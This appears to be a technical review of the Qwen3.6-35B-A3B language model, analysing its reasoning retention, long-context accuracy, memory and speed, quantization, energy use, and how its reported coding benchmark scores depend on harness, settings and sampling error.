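On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, removing old reasoning raised the cost for Qwen3-30B-A3B by 73 percent and made no clear difference to its success. On HotpotQA, where the agent had to combine facts from several paragraphs, removal appeared to lower the cost, but the share of fully correct answers fell by 9 to 23 percentage points across the four models tested. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 ScienceWorld tasks without its old reasoning, compared with 3 when it was kept, although the study used an unusual prompt format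 for that model.

Whether removing the reasoning costs more or less than keeping it depends on what the server reuses. For the same recorded ScienceWorld runs with Qwen3-8B, removing it cost 1.74 times as much as keeping it when the server reused generated text, and 0.34 times as much when the server reused nothing.

Wisznia and colleagues also work out when keeping a piece of reasoning stops paying off. Suppose *r* tokens of reasoning come after *H* tokens of earlier text and before *a* tokens of visible output. Removing the reasoning means processing the output again once. Keeping it means that every later token has *r* more tokens to attend to. With full reuse, the two options cost the same after

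*L** = (*a*/*r*) × (*P** + *H* + (*a* + 1)/2)

further tokens. *P** is the text length at which attending to earlier tokens takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the work on a token. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B it is about 30,000, by calculation from the published dimensions. After 20,000 tokens of earlier text, 2,000 tokens of reasoning that lead to a seven-token answer would be worth keeping for only about 170 more tokens. If they lead to a 4,000-token command, the figure is about 104,000. Coding agents often write long commands and whole files, so keeping their reasoning should often be cheaper. This calculation assumes that the model writes the same text either way, so it does not test whether the model reasons less when it can see its old reasoning.

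*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested that directly with a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash, in four kinds of conversation, none of which resembles coding. Keeping earlier reasoning made new reasoning shorter in social role-play and emotional support, but longer in charity appeals and price bargaining. Average results improved only in bargaining.

The results for tool use are more favourable. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found gains of about 2 to 5 percent for reasoning models on a multi-turn tool-calling test. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the developer MiniMax reports consistent gains for its own models, especially in web research and software engineering.

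However, old reasoning seems to matter less than new reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to track a changing situation. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model with the same two kinds of attention layer as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, broke the rules in 15.2 percent of decisions without reasoning and in 3.4 to 4.8 percent with it. Qwen3-8B's rate of rule-breaking stayed low even when the software deleted the reasoning after every turn.

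On this evidence, preserve_thinking is a sensible choice for coding agents on a server that reuses earlier text. The claim that it reduces the number of tokens the model writes is plausible but unproven.

### Room for reasoning and for video

The Qwen team advises keeping a context window of at least 128,000 tokens, partly because it says reasoning may suffer in a smaller one. For very hard problems, the team suggests allowing up to 81,920 output tokens. That leaves 49,152 tokens for the input in a 131,072-token window, the size used in Alibaba Cloud's sample configuration for the coding agent OpenClaw.

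*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) shows how a tight output limit can hurt accuracy. Qwen3-32B had to complete a counting task over 100,000 tokens of text, with a limit of 4,096 tokens for its reply. In the simplest version, with one item to count, it was right 22 times out of 30 without thinking and 14 times with thinking. In 12 of the 16 failures with thinking, the reply hit the limit, mostly after repeating the same phrases. A higher limit might have prevented some of these failures, but would not necessarily have stopped the repetition.

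Many users will have a smaller context window than the team recommends. vLLM's guide limits the window to 64,000 tokens on a 32 GB RTX 5090 graphics card, and its example for a set of Intel cards sets it to 8,192. Alibaba used windows of 200,000 tokens for the SWE-bench tests and 256,000 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the model may not match its published coding scores with a much smaller window.

Long videos can take up most of the native window. The standard settings limit the size of video input to save computation. For videos of about an hour, the Qwen team recommends raising the limit to 469,762,048 pixels over all frames, which corresponds to 229,376 (224K) video tokens of 2,048 pixels each. This leaves 32,768 tokens in the native window for the question, the reasoning and the answer.

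The higher limit allows the software to sample more frames, but an hour of video must still be greatly reduced. At the default rate of two frames per second, an hour has 7,200 frames, with about 32 tokens for each. That works out to about 65,000 pixels per frame, or an image roughly 256 pixels square. Small text on a screen would probably be unreadable at that size. A developer can sample fewer frames to keep more detail in each.

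Alibaba's results show little progress on long video since Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On two long-video benchmarks, LVBench and MLVU, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 71.4 and 86.2, compared with 71.4 and 85.6 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

### How well the model uses long texts

A model can accept much longer inputs than it uses well. Alibaba's release tables contain no test of finding information in long texts. The coding-agent tests can involve long inputs, but it is unclear from a failed task whether the model overlooked something or made a different kind of mistake.

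AA-LCR is an independent test that Artificial Analysis (2025) designed to resemble office work with long documents. It has 100 questions on 30 sets of documents, with about 100,000 tokens of input per question, according to Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)*. Simple retrieval is not enough because the model has to combine information from several places. Design for Online's *Qwen* reproduces a score of 63.7 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in thinking mode, and a separate listing on the same site gives 56.7 percent in non-thinking mode. The model gets more than a third of the questions wrong on inputs that fill well under half its native context window.

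These scores probably come from an earlier version of the test. Kimi K3 has the highest score on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, at 88.7 percent, but the two versions may differ in difficulty.

The model does much better at finding isolated facts. OpenWeightBench's *Needle in a Haystack* hides ten invented facts in 120,000 tokens of German fiction and source code. Half of the score is for finding them, 20 percent is for a summary, and 30 percent is for questions about the book, including two whose answers are not in the text. A 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 96 percent, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 88. If all ten facts count equally, with no partial credit, the newer model must have found every one to score 96.

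The test is small, so the eight-point gap between the two models corresponds to less than two of the hidden facts. Gemma-4-E4B, a much smaller model from Google, also scored 96 percent, which suggests that the test is too easy to distinguish between good models.

The contrast between the two tests fits the findings of Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Context Length*. They collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and marked the passages needed to answer each one. Longer texts lowered scores only slightly when those passages were close together, but sharply when they were scattered. This was true of all four models tested, which included Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B but not Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Doubling the number of dependent reasoning steps lowered scores about as much as doubling the length of the text.

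The information needed to fix a software bug is often scattered, for example across a function in one file, a setting in another and an error message from much earlier in the session. The AA-LCR score is therefore likely to be a better guide to this kind of work than the score for finding hidden facts, although neither test measures coding.

### Beyond 262,144 tokens

No published test seems to have measured the accuracy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B above 262,144 tokens. The two tests above stop at about 120,000 tokens, so there is also little direct evidence for the upper half of the native window.

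Some users have run the model with larger windows. In *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti*, njannasch tested windows of up to 400,000 tokens on a consumer graphics card and recorded memory use and speed. FriendliAI lists a quantized copy that ran with a window of 524,288 tokens on four AMD cards. The copy's creator checked its output only by generating text and ran no benchmark. These experiments show that the software accepts such lengths, but they don't show that the model can make use of that much text.

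Results for other Qwen models suggest that accuracy would fall. Wizwand's *Long-context Evaluation on RULER ultra-long context official (Context Length Sweep)* lists these scores on RULER, the set of retrieval tests mentioned earlier:

| Model | 128K tokens | 512K tokens | 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | 96.0 | 86.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 93.9 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
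| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 89.1 | 78.4 | 72.8 |

Qwen3-Next, which also uses hybrid attention, is the most similar of the three to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its score falls by almost 16 points between 128,000 and a million tokens. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has ten full-attention layers instead of twelve and was trained differently, so it could do better or worse.

Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, an earlier and much larger model, did much better on an easier test, which was to find one important frame in a long video. According to the Qwen team's report, quoted by Willison (2025), it was right every time at up to 256,000 tokens and 99.5 percent of the time at a million tokens with YaRN. The test does not require combining scattered evidence, so this result does not show that a model could reason over a million tokens of code. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's successor, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has a million-token window.

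## Memory, speed and energy in use

A language model runs in two phases. In prefill, the computer processes the prompt, passing many tokens through each layer together. In decode, it writes the answer with a separate pass for each token. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) explains that arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory speed often limits decode when there are few requests.

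vLLM's measurements on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from NVIDIA, show the difference. With a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of 256, the model read 6,265 tokens per second and wrote 97.7. By calculation, the prompt took about 1.3 seconds and the answer 2.6, although the prompt was more than 30 times as long.

To generate a token, the processor has to read every active parameter from memory. When handling a single request, it uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the 2.95 billion active parameters take up 5.9 GB. Apple's M4 Max chip can read 546 GB per second from memory, so it could generate at most about 93 tokens per second. With a dense model of 27 billion parameters, the chip would have to read 54 GB per token and could generate at most about 10 tokens per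 second.

Long texts slow down both phases. neroued, in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for NInfer*, measured this on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory, with one request at a time:

| Prompt (tokens) | Prefill (tokens per second) | Wait for the first token | Decode (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,680 | 15,544 | 0.5 s | 271 |
| 64,512 | 10,809 | 6.0 s | 243 |
| 130,048 | 7,828 | 16.7 s | 219 |
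| 260,096 | 5,157 | 50.6 s | 188 |

Decode slows by less than a third over this range and prefill by two thirds. A coding agent with a nearly full window could therefore wait almost a minute for its first token if the software cannot reuse earlier computation.

### Many requests at once

A server usually handles many conversations together, passing one token from each through the model in a single step. With a dense model, it reads each parameter once per step and uses it for every token. A mixture of experts sends different tokens to different experts, so the server has to read more parameters per step as conversations are added.

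Lan (2026), in *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, gives a formula for the expected number of different experts that *n* tokens use in a layer:

*N*(1 − *q*ⁿ), with *q* = 1 − *m*/*N*

*N* is the number of experts in the layer and *m* is the number the router picks for each token. Like the earlier estimates for 32 and 128 tokens, the formula assumes that routing is even and independent. The table applies it to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with *N* = 256 and *m* = 8, and compares the amount read per step with the amount for a dense model of 27 billion parameters.

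| Requests | Different experts per layer | Parameters read per step, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Parameters read per step, dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.95 billion | 27 billion |
| 4 | 31 | 5.8 billion | 27 billion |
| 16 | 102 | 14.8 billion | 27 billion |
| 32 | 163 | 22.5 billion | 27 billion |
| 128 | 252 | 33.6 billion | 27 billion |

The sparse model's ninefold advantage in reading weights from memory shrinks quickly as more requests are processed together, and disappears at about 47. Real tokens share more experts than this estimate assumes, so the actual crossover should come later. The saving in arithmetic does not shrink, because each token still passes through only eight routed experts per layer.

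Serving several requests together is still efficient. *kyaky/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-NVFP4* compares four 4-bit versions of the model, which generated 170 to 224 tokens per second for a single request and a total of 1,422 to 1,646 for 16 simultaneous requests. With 16 requests, each user therefore got roughly half the speed of a single user, while the server produced seven to nine times as much text.

### How much memory the model needs

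The computer has to hold all the experts. Yang and Armour list the weights at 67.0 GiB (about 72 GB) in the 16-bit version and 34.9 GiB (37.5 GB) in Alibaba's 8-bit version. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, gives these total memory requirements in its Qwen guide:

| Bits per parameter | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70 GB | 55 GB |
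| 8 | 38 GB | 30 GB |
| 6 | 30 GB | 24 GB |
| 4 | 23 GB | 18 GB |
| 3 | 17 GB | 15 GB |

These figures leave little room for the KV cache of a long text. For the 16-bit version, vLLM recommends one H200 or two H100s, which are NVIDIA data-centre processors. The weights would fit in a single H100's 80 GB with little space to spare. The 8-bit version runs on one H100 and is slightly too large for a 32 GB consumer card.

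At 4 bits, the model fits on an RTX 5090 or, with a short context, on a 24 GB machine. The four files kyaky compared are between 22.5 and 24.7 GB. Storing all 36 billion parameters at exactly 4 bits each would take 18 GB. The files are larger because they also contain scaling factors and some layers at higher precision.

neroued ran prompts of 260,096 tokens on the RTX 5090 with a 22.4 GB file and an 8-bit KV cache. So vLLM's 64,000-token limit for that card seems to come from the software and its settings rather than the card.

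If the weights do not fit in fast memory, some software can keep part of them in ordinary memory. Yang and Armour tried this with two larger Qwen3.5 models, moving 57 percent of one model's weights and 91 percent of the other's. Runs took 7 to 19 times as long as expected for models that fit. The server was handling 14 to 131 requests at a time, so each step probably needed 27 to 97 percent of the experts. With a single user, each step would need far fewer experts, and the slowdown should be smaller.

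### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each parameter with the nearest value from a short list. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block.

Many 4-bit versions of this model use NVFP4, a format for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of processors. Unsloth explains that it uses blocks of 16 parameters, each with an 8-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per parameter. Each parameter is stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and this value is multiplied by the block's scaling factor. For example, if the largest parameter in a block is 0.12, the software chooses a factor of 0.02. A parameter of 0.053 then falls between the available values 0.04 and 0.06, and is rounded to 0.06 because that is closer.

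The 8-bit copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on FriendliAI has much smaller errors, about 0.63 percent overall. Its creator quantized only the routed experts. The router stayed at 16 bits because an error in it can make the model use a different expert, and the extra precision adds only about 40 MB.

The attention layers are also worth keeping at higher precision. *Any-Rate* (2026) found that storing only the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B at 2 bits raised perplexity by 1.4. Storing only the attention layers at 2 bits raised it to more than 50, although they hold just 3 percent of the parameters. With the experts at 2 bits, the model kept about 95 percent of its average accuracy, and the main loss was on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

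### What quantization does to quality

Most exam-style tests show little or no loss at 4 bits. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B NVFP4* gives some of the most useful results because it also covers tool use and agentic coding:

| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 92.9 | 91.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 77.3 | 74.7 |
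| BFCL v4, multi-turn (tool use) | 62.3 | 58.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 54.8 | 50.2 |

The largest losses are in multi-step work. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference is equivalent to 23 of the 500 tasks. That could partly be chance, but scores for programming and tool use also drop. Agent tests are therefore a better guide than exam scores for choosing a 4-bit version for a coding agent.

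Other 4-bit versions may do better. A copy of the Hugging Face card for NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B NVFP4* (2026), released on 28 May, shows differences of less than one point on eight tests. On one of them, τ²-Bench Telecom, which involves tool use, the score fell from 95.5 to 94.7. None of the eight requires the model to repair a large software project. Unsloth also found almost equal scores for its 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions on three exam-style tests. The answers were similar in length, which matters because longer answers could have cancelled out the gain in speed.

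Varying the number of bits per parameter across the model can reduce its size further. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how sensitive each part of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was to quantization and gave more bits to the sensitive parts. At an average of 3.73 bits per parameter, the model kept 99.8 percent of its scores on seven tests. The tests used short questions and school mathematics, so they are weak evidence of performance on long agent tasks.

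### Drafting several tokens at once

The model has an extra layer for multi-token prediction (MTP). When software uses this layer, it drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. The main model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then generates the next token itself. Drafting should not change the quality of the answer, because the main model checks every drafted token before it is kept.

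If each draft passes the check with probability *a*, provided that those before it have passed, then a step with *k* drafts produces on average

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *aᵏ* tokens.

With three drafted tokens and an acceptance probability of 0.8, each step produces an average of 2.95 tokens. Drafting saves time if the whole step takes less than 2.95 times as long as an ordinary one.

neroued measured large gains with three drafts on the RTX 5090. The table gives the share of drafted tokens the main model accepted.

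| Type of text | Accepted drafts | Tokens per step | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 37.7% | 2.13 | 396 |
| Translation | 66.6% | 3.00 | 559 |
| Code | 71.0% | 3.13 | 577 |
| Structured output | 87.2% | 3.62 | 661 |

Without drafting, the same software generated 271 tokens per second after a 7,680-token prompt. The speedup from drafting ranges from about 1.5 times for stories to 2.4 times for structured output, though the comparison is approximate because the prompts were different. The calculated time per step was about 5.4 milliseconds with drafting for every type of text, and 3.7 without it, so almost all the variation in speed comes from how predictable the text is.

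Other software gains much less. Unsloth claims a speed-up of about 1.5 to 2 times on its download page for the MTP version, but the benchmarks in its Qwen guide show only 1.15 to 1.25 times for this model, compared with 1.4 to 2 times for the dense Qwen3.6-27B. Unsloth recommends two draft tokens in most setups because the acceptance rate falls from 83 to 50 percent with four.

A dense model reads the same parameters whether it checks one token or four, but a sparse model may need new experts for each token. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) found that four consecutive tokens in Qwen3-30B used 19.5 different experts per layer on average. That is fewer than the 29.1 expected from uniform routing, but 2.4 times as many as one token uses.

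Software may not benefit from this overlap. Lan found that, for short checks, two common programs, llama.cpp and MLX-LM, process each token's experts separately, even when two tokens need the same one. Lan modified them to read each shared expert only once, but the new routines moved data more slowly and saved time only in checks of at least five to eight tokens, if at all. Lan also tested llama.cpp on an Apple computer with a separate small model writing the drafts, and ordinary decoding was fastest for 33 of 37 prompts. MTP's built-in prediction layer usually takes less computation to run than a separate model, so this is a harder case than MTP.

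Drafting can also reduce a busy server's total output, because every rejected draft uses processing time that could have gone to another request. Unsloth's model card describes MTP as giving faster decoding but somewhat less throughput, though it includes no figure. MTP is therefore more useful for a person running one coding session than for a server with a full queue.

### Speed beside the dense Qwen3.6-27B

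Unsloth compared 4-bit versions of the two Qwen3.6 models on a B200, a Blackwell data-centre processor. The table shows the speed for each user and the server's total output, both in tokens per second.

| 4-bit version | Measure | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | per user | 115.6 | 240.8 | 2.1 |
| NVIDIA | total | 2,403 | 8,721 | 3.6 |
| Unsloth | per user | 125.9 | 295.2 | 2.3 |
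| Unsloth | total | 6,863 | 15,636 | 2.3 |

Unsloth says it ran its benchmarks with 128 simultaneous requests, but the speeds per user probably come from a test with fewer. At 295 tokens per second each, 128 users would receive about 37,800 tokens per second in total, more than twice the measured output.

Tests on two linked DGX Sparks give similar ratios. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 35B-A3B MoE* reports 118 to 130 tokens per second, and Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B*, using the same software, reports 42 to 53. At matching text lengths, the sparse model is 2.2 to 3.1 times as fast.

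The gap is much smaller than the ninefold difference in active parameters, partly because 4-bit versions do not store everything at 4 bits. Red Hat AI's version keeps the Gated DeltaNet layers, the output layer and the routers at 16 bits. By calculation, it reads about 3.9 GB per token, whereas 2.95 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each would take only 1.7 GB. A dense 27-billion-parameter model stored entirely at 4.5 bits would read about 15 GB, about four times as much as Red Hat AI's version. Real 4-bit versions of the dense model also keep some layers at higher precision, so the ratio depends on the version.

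The FriendliAI copy has the same limitation. At 16 bits, generating each token requires reading 1.88 GiB of weights for the eight active experts and another 1.88 GiB for the Gated DeltaNet layers. Storing the experts at 8 bits nearly halves the file size but, by calculation, cuts the data read per token by only about a sixth. That version generated 65 to 71 tokens per second on four AMD RX 7900 XTX cards.

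Some work, such as starting each operation on the processor and choosing the next token, also takes about the same time however many parameters are active. If the time per token is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the active parameters, Unsloth's two speeds imply a fixed time of about 2.8 milliseconds, out of 3.4 for the sparse model and 7.9 for the dense one. This estimate is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it shows how fixed work can make the speedup much smaller than the reduction in active parameters.

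Small experts also use memory bandwidth less efficiently. Lan measured the expert operation of Qwen3-30B-A3B on an M4 Max with two tokens per pass. The standard routine moved 131 GB per second, about a quarter of what the chip's memory can deliver.

Arithmetic limits speed more when a server handles many requests at once. When Unsloth ran its 27B version with a routine poorly suited to 4-bit arithmetic, speed per user fell by only 16 percent, but total output fell from 6,863 to 2,127 tokens per second. The sparse model needs much less arithmetic per token, which is probably why it stays faster on a busy server even though it has to read nearly all its experts.

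### Energy

Yang and Armour measured how much energy 86 versions of open-weight models used on seven benchmarks and six kinds of hardware. They counted thinking on and thinking off as separate configurations, for a total of 134. They kept each server fully loaded and recorded the energy used by its graphics processors, leaving out cooling and most other equipment.

Active parameter count predicted energy use only weakly, with a rank correlation between 0.28 and 0.52 (1 would mean that the two ranked the models identically). The number of tokens a model wrote predicted it better, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.79, but still gave the wrong order for 18 to 24 percent of pairs of models. Answer length and energy per token both varied widely between models, so a sparse model that writes very long answers can use more energy than a larger model that writes short ones.

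Turning on thinking multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points. The Qwen models gained less, and 8 of 14 pairs scored lower with thinking on. The limits on answer length, from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, explain much of this. In the four Qwen configurations with the largest losses, between 25 and 62 percent of answers reached the limit.

Using the developers' 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones cut energy use by about 27 percent and changed the median score by only 0.15 points. Quantization is therefore a more dependable way to save energy than choosing a model by its number of active parameters.

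The study includes 16-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each with thinking on and off. The appendix lists the sizes of the weights but gives no separate energy figures for these versions. With thinking on, the 16-bit version was not among the most efficient configurations on the RTX PRO 6000, a 96 GB workstation card, because another configuration scored at least as well with less energy. It joined that group only when Yang and Armour assumed that unfinished answers would have been right as often as finished ones and would have used no extra energy. That assumption is generous, because finishing those answers would have taken more energy.

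The model will probably use more energy per token than these tests suggest when it handles one request at a time. Yang and Armour tested seven configurations of other models on a server with eight H100s, and energy per token was on average 6.6 times as high with a single request as under full load. In the single-request tests, energy per token did rise with active parameters, from 9.8 joules for a model with 12 billion to 33 joules for a dense model with 70 billion.

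## The coding scores: SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0

Alibaba's main coding results for the model are 73.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 51.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent resolves reported issues in existing Python projects. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, it does a wider range of technical jobs from a command line. Both scores depend on the model and on the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, runs its commands and returns the results.

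### From bug report to verdict

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from an issue that developers reported and fixed on GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced software engineers chose them in 2024 from 1,699 tasks in the original SWE-bench, with three engineers checking each task. The tasks come from 12 projects, but Willison counts 231 from the web framework Django and 75 from the mathematics library SymPy, which together make up 61 percent of the benchmark.

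In the task django-11451, for example, the issue is about a Django function that checks a user's login. When a program calls the function without a username, it needlessly searches the database for a matching user. The agent receives the issue text and a copy of Django from before the fix, and has to find the function and change it.

Django's developers solved the problem with two lines that end the function early if the username or password is missing. Some websites identify users by another field, such as an email address, and the function looks for that field when it has no username. If the new lines come before this step, those websites will reject valid logins.

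When the agent finishes, the grading software applies its changes as a patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs two sets of tests that the agent does not see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which can catch side effects such as the rejected logins. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. Nobody reviews the code, so a clumsy fix counts as much as a clear one. A score of 73.4 percent means the model solved 367 of the 500 tasks.

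### Jobs in a terminal

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, according to Hugging Face's *TB2 evaluation progress* (2026). Each task has written instructions, tests and a file that sets up a container, an isolated Linux system for the agent to work in. The tests run in the same container after the agent stops, so they check the state the agent left the system in.

In the task make-doom-for-mips, for example, the agent has to compile the 1993 video game Doom for MIPS, a processor family that ordinary servers don't use. It needs a compiler that can produce MIPS programs, and it has to fix the errors that come up when compiling old code for an unfamiliar system. In another task, train-fasttext, it has to train a text classifier.

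Alibaba ran the whole benchmark five times and reported the average. By calculation, 51.5 percent corresponds to 229 successes in 445 attempts.

### Alibaba's settings and the official limits

Alibaba Cloud gives these settings for the two tests:

| Setting | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | internal, with a shell and file-editing tools | Terminus-2 |
| Context window | 200,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
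| Temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Longest reply | not stated | 80,000 tokens |
| Time limit | not stated | 3 hours |
| Computer | not stated | 32 processor cores, 48 GB of memory |
| Runs | not stated | 5 |

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and a lower value favours the most likely ones. The model card on Hugging Face recommends 0.6 for precise coding work, so a developer who follows this advice runs the model at a different temperature from the one Alibaba used in its tests. Alibaba's internal SWE-bench harness is a bigger obstacle to repeating the test, because outsiders have to substitute their own.

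Terminal-Bench's official rules limit the time, memory, storage and processor use for each task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that other developers publish scores obtained under these limits, while Alibaba ignores them when scoring its Qwen models.

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services ran 13 closed models with and without the limits. They estimated that removing the limits adds roughly 5 to 10 points. The average gain calculated from their results was 5.6 points, with a range of 0.7 to 11.9. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time, including the Doom and fastText tasks.

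They did not run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B under the official limits. The three closed models that scored below 50 percent under the limits gained between 0.7 and 5.6 points without them. If Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained a similar amount, its official score would be between about 46 and 51 percent. The difference could be larger on a slow server, because the time the model takes to write its answers counts towards the time limit.

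### Sampling error

A different set of tasks would have given a somewhat different score. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* tasks, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.734 and *n* = 500, the margin of error is 3.9 percentage points, so the model's success rate on similar issues could plausibly be between 69.5 and 77.3 percent.

Repeated runs on the same 500 tasks would vary less. Gupta and colleagues ran the benchmark five times and found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 72.92 percent of the tasks with one attempt and 77.76 percent with two. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a task, a second attempt raises its chance of solving it at least once by *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance of a single attempt. The 4.84-point difference is therefore the average variance within a task, which implies a margin of about 1.9 points for one run on the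 same tasks.

Terminal-Bench is much less precise because it has only 89 tasks. A score of 51.5 percent from a single run has a margin of error of 10.4 points. Running the benchmark five times reduces the effect of luck on each task but adds no new tasks. Treating all 445 attempts as independent gives a margin of 4.6 points, which is too narrow for judging how the model would do on other terminal jobs. The right margin for that purpose is between 4.6 and 10.4 points.

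In Alibaba's table, the model is 1.6 points behind Qwen3.5-27B on SWE-bench Verified. That is a gap of eight tasks, which is too small to rank the two models given these margins. Its 3.4-point lead over Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a little more than luck between runs would usually produce, but it is weak evidence of how the two compare on bugs outside the benchmark. The 21-point lead over Gemma 4-31B is far too large to be chance. On Terminal-Bench, the model leads all three by 8.6 to 11 points, which is also more than luck between runs would normally explain. But sampling error does not include the effect of the harness, which can be larger than any of these gaps except the one with Gemma on SWE-bench Verified.

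### Independent runs

Several groups outside Alibaba have tested the model on the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tester | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Alibaba Cloud | internal | 73.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gupta and colleagues | Simple Strands Agent | 72.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong | OpenHands | 67.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong | Claude Code | 63.4 |
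| SWE-bench Verified | Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong | OpenCode | 60.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Alibaba Cloud | Terminus-2 | 51.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gupta and colleagues | Simple Strands Agent | 48.8 |

Gupta and colleagues' results are the best confirmation of Alibaba's scores. They ran each benchmark five times and counted every failure against the model, including those caused by the computer system. Both of Alibaba's scores fall within their margins of 1.7 points for SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 for Terminal-Bench. Their Terminal-Bench runs also did not follow the official limits.

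However, they designed their harness to get the most out of each model. It rejects an edit if the text to replace appears more than once in the file, and it shows the model exactly what each successful edit changed. When a command produces too much output, the harness cuts the middle and keeps the end, where test results usually appear. It also adapts its tools and prompts to each model family. With this harness, the team matched or beat the model developer's published score in 61 of 66 cases. This shows that 73.4 percent is attainable outside Alibaba, but programmers may not get it from an ordinary coding tool.

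The Huawei and Hong Kong results are closer to what such a developer would see. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model with three widely available harnesses, and it solved 30 to 64 fewer tasks than in Alibaba's test. Red Hat AI's score for the 16-bit model was lower still, at 54.8 percent.

Part of the shortfall may come from a model's unfamiliarity with a harness. Du and colleagues further trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in each of the three harnesses. Its score rose from 64.0 to 70.4 percent in OpenHands, from 62.4 to 68.2 in Claude Code and from 57.2 to 66.6 in OpenCode. The score rose most in OpenCode, where it had been lowest, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8. The training may also have made the model better at fixing bugs in general, so familiarity may not explain all of the gain.

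Limits on the length of a run also affect scores. Uni-Agent's *Inference and Verification* lists Qwen3.5-9B at 53.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified with 100 turns and a 64,000-token context window, and at 65.6 percent with 200 turns and 128,000 tokens.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested this kind of constraint on a 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model had a 20,480-token context window and 480 seconds for each of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The basic harness kept the whole conversation in the window and stopped when it was full. A modified version shortened older tool results once the window was half full and intervened when the model kept repeating a failing command. These changes raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72.

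On 316 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, with a 49,152-token window, a similar change raised the number solved from 31 to 72. With the full 262,144-token window, the two configurations solved about the same number of tasks on both benchmarks. Managing the conversation well therefore matters most to people who run the model on a small machine with a short window.

### Why Terminal-Bench results vary so much

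Two other results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are well below Alibaba's 51.5 percent. Uni-Agent reports 42.53 percent from a single run with a 200,000-token context window. The run probably left out two of the 89 tasks, because 42.53 percent matches 37 solved tasks out of 87 but no whole number out of 89. The margin of error for one run is about 10 points, so chance alone could account for most of the difference from Alibaba's score.

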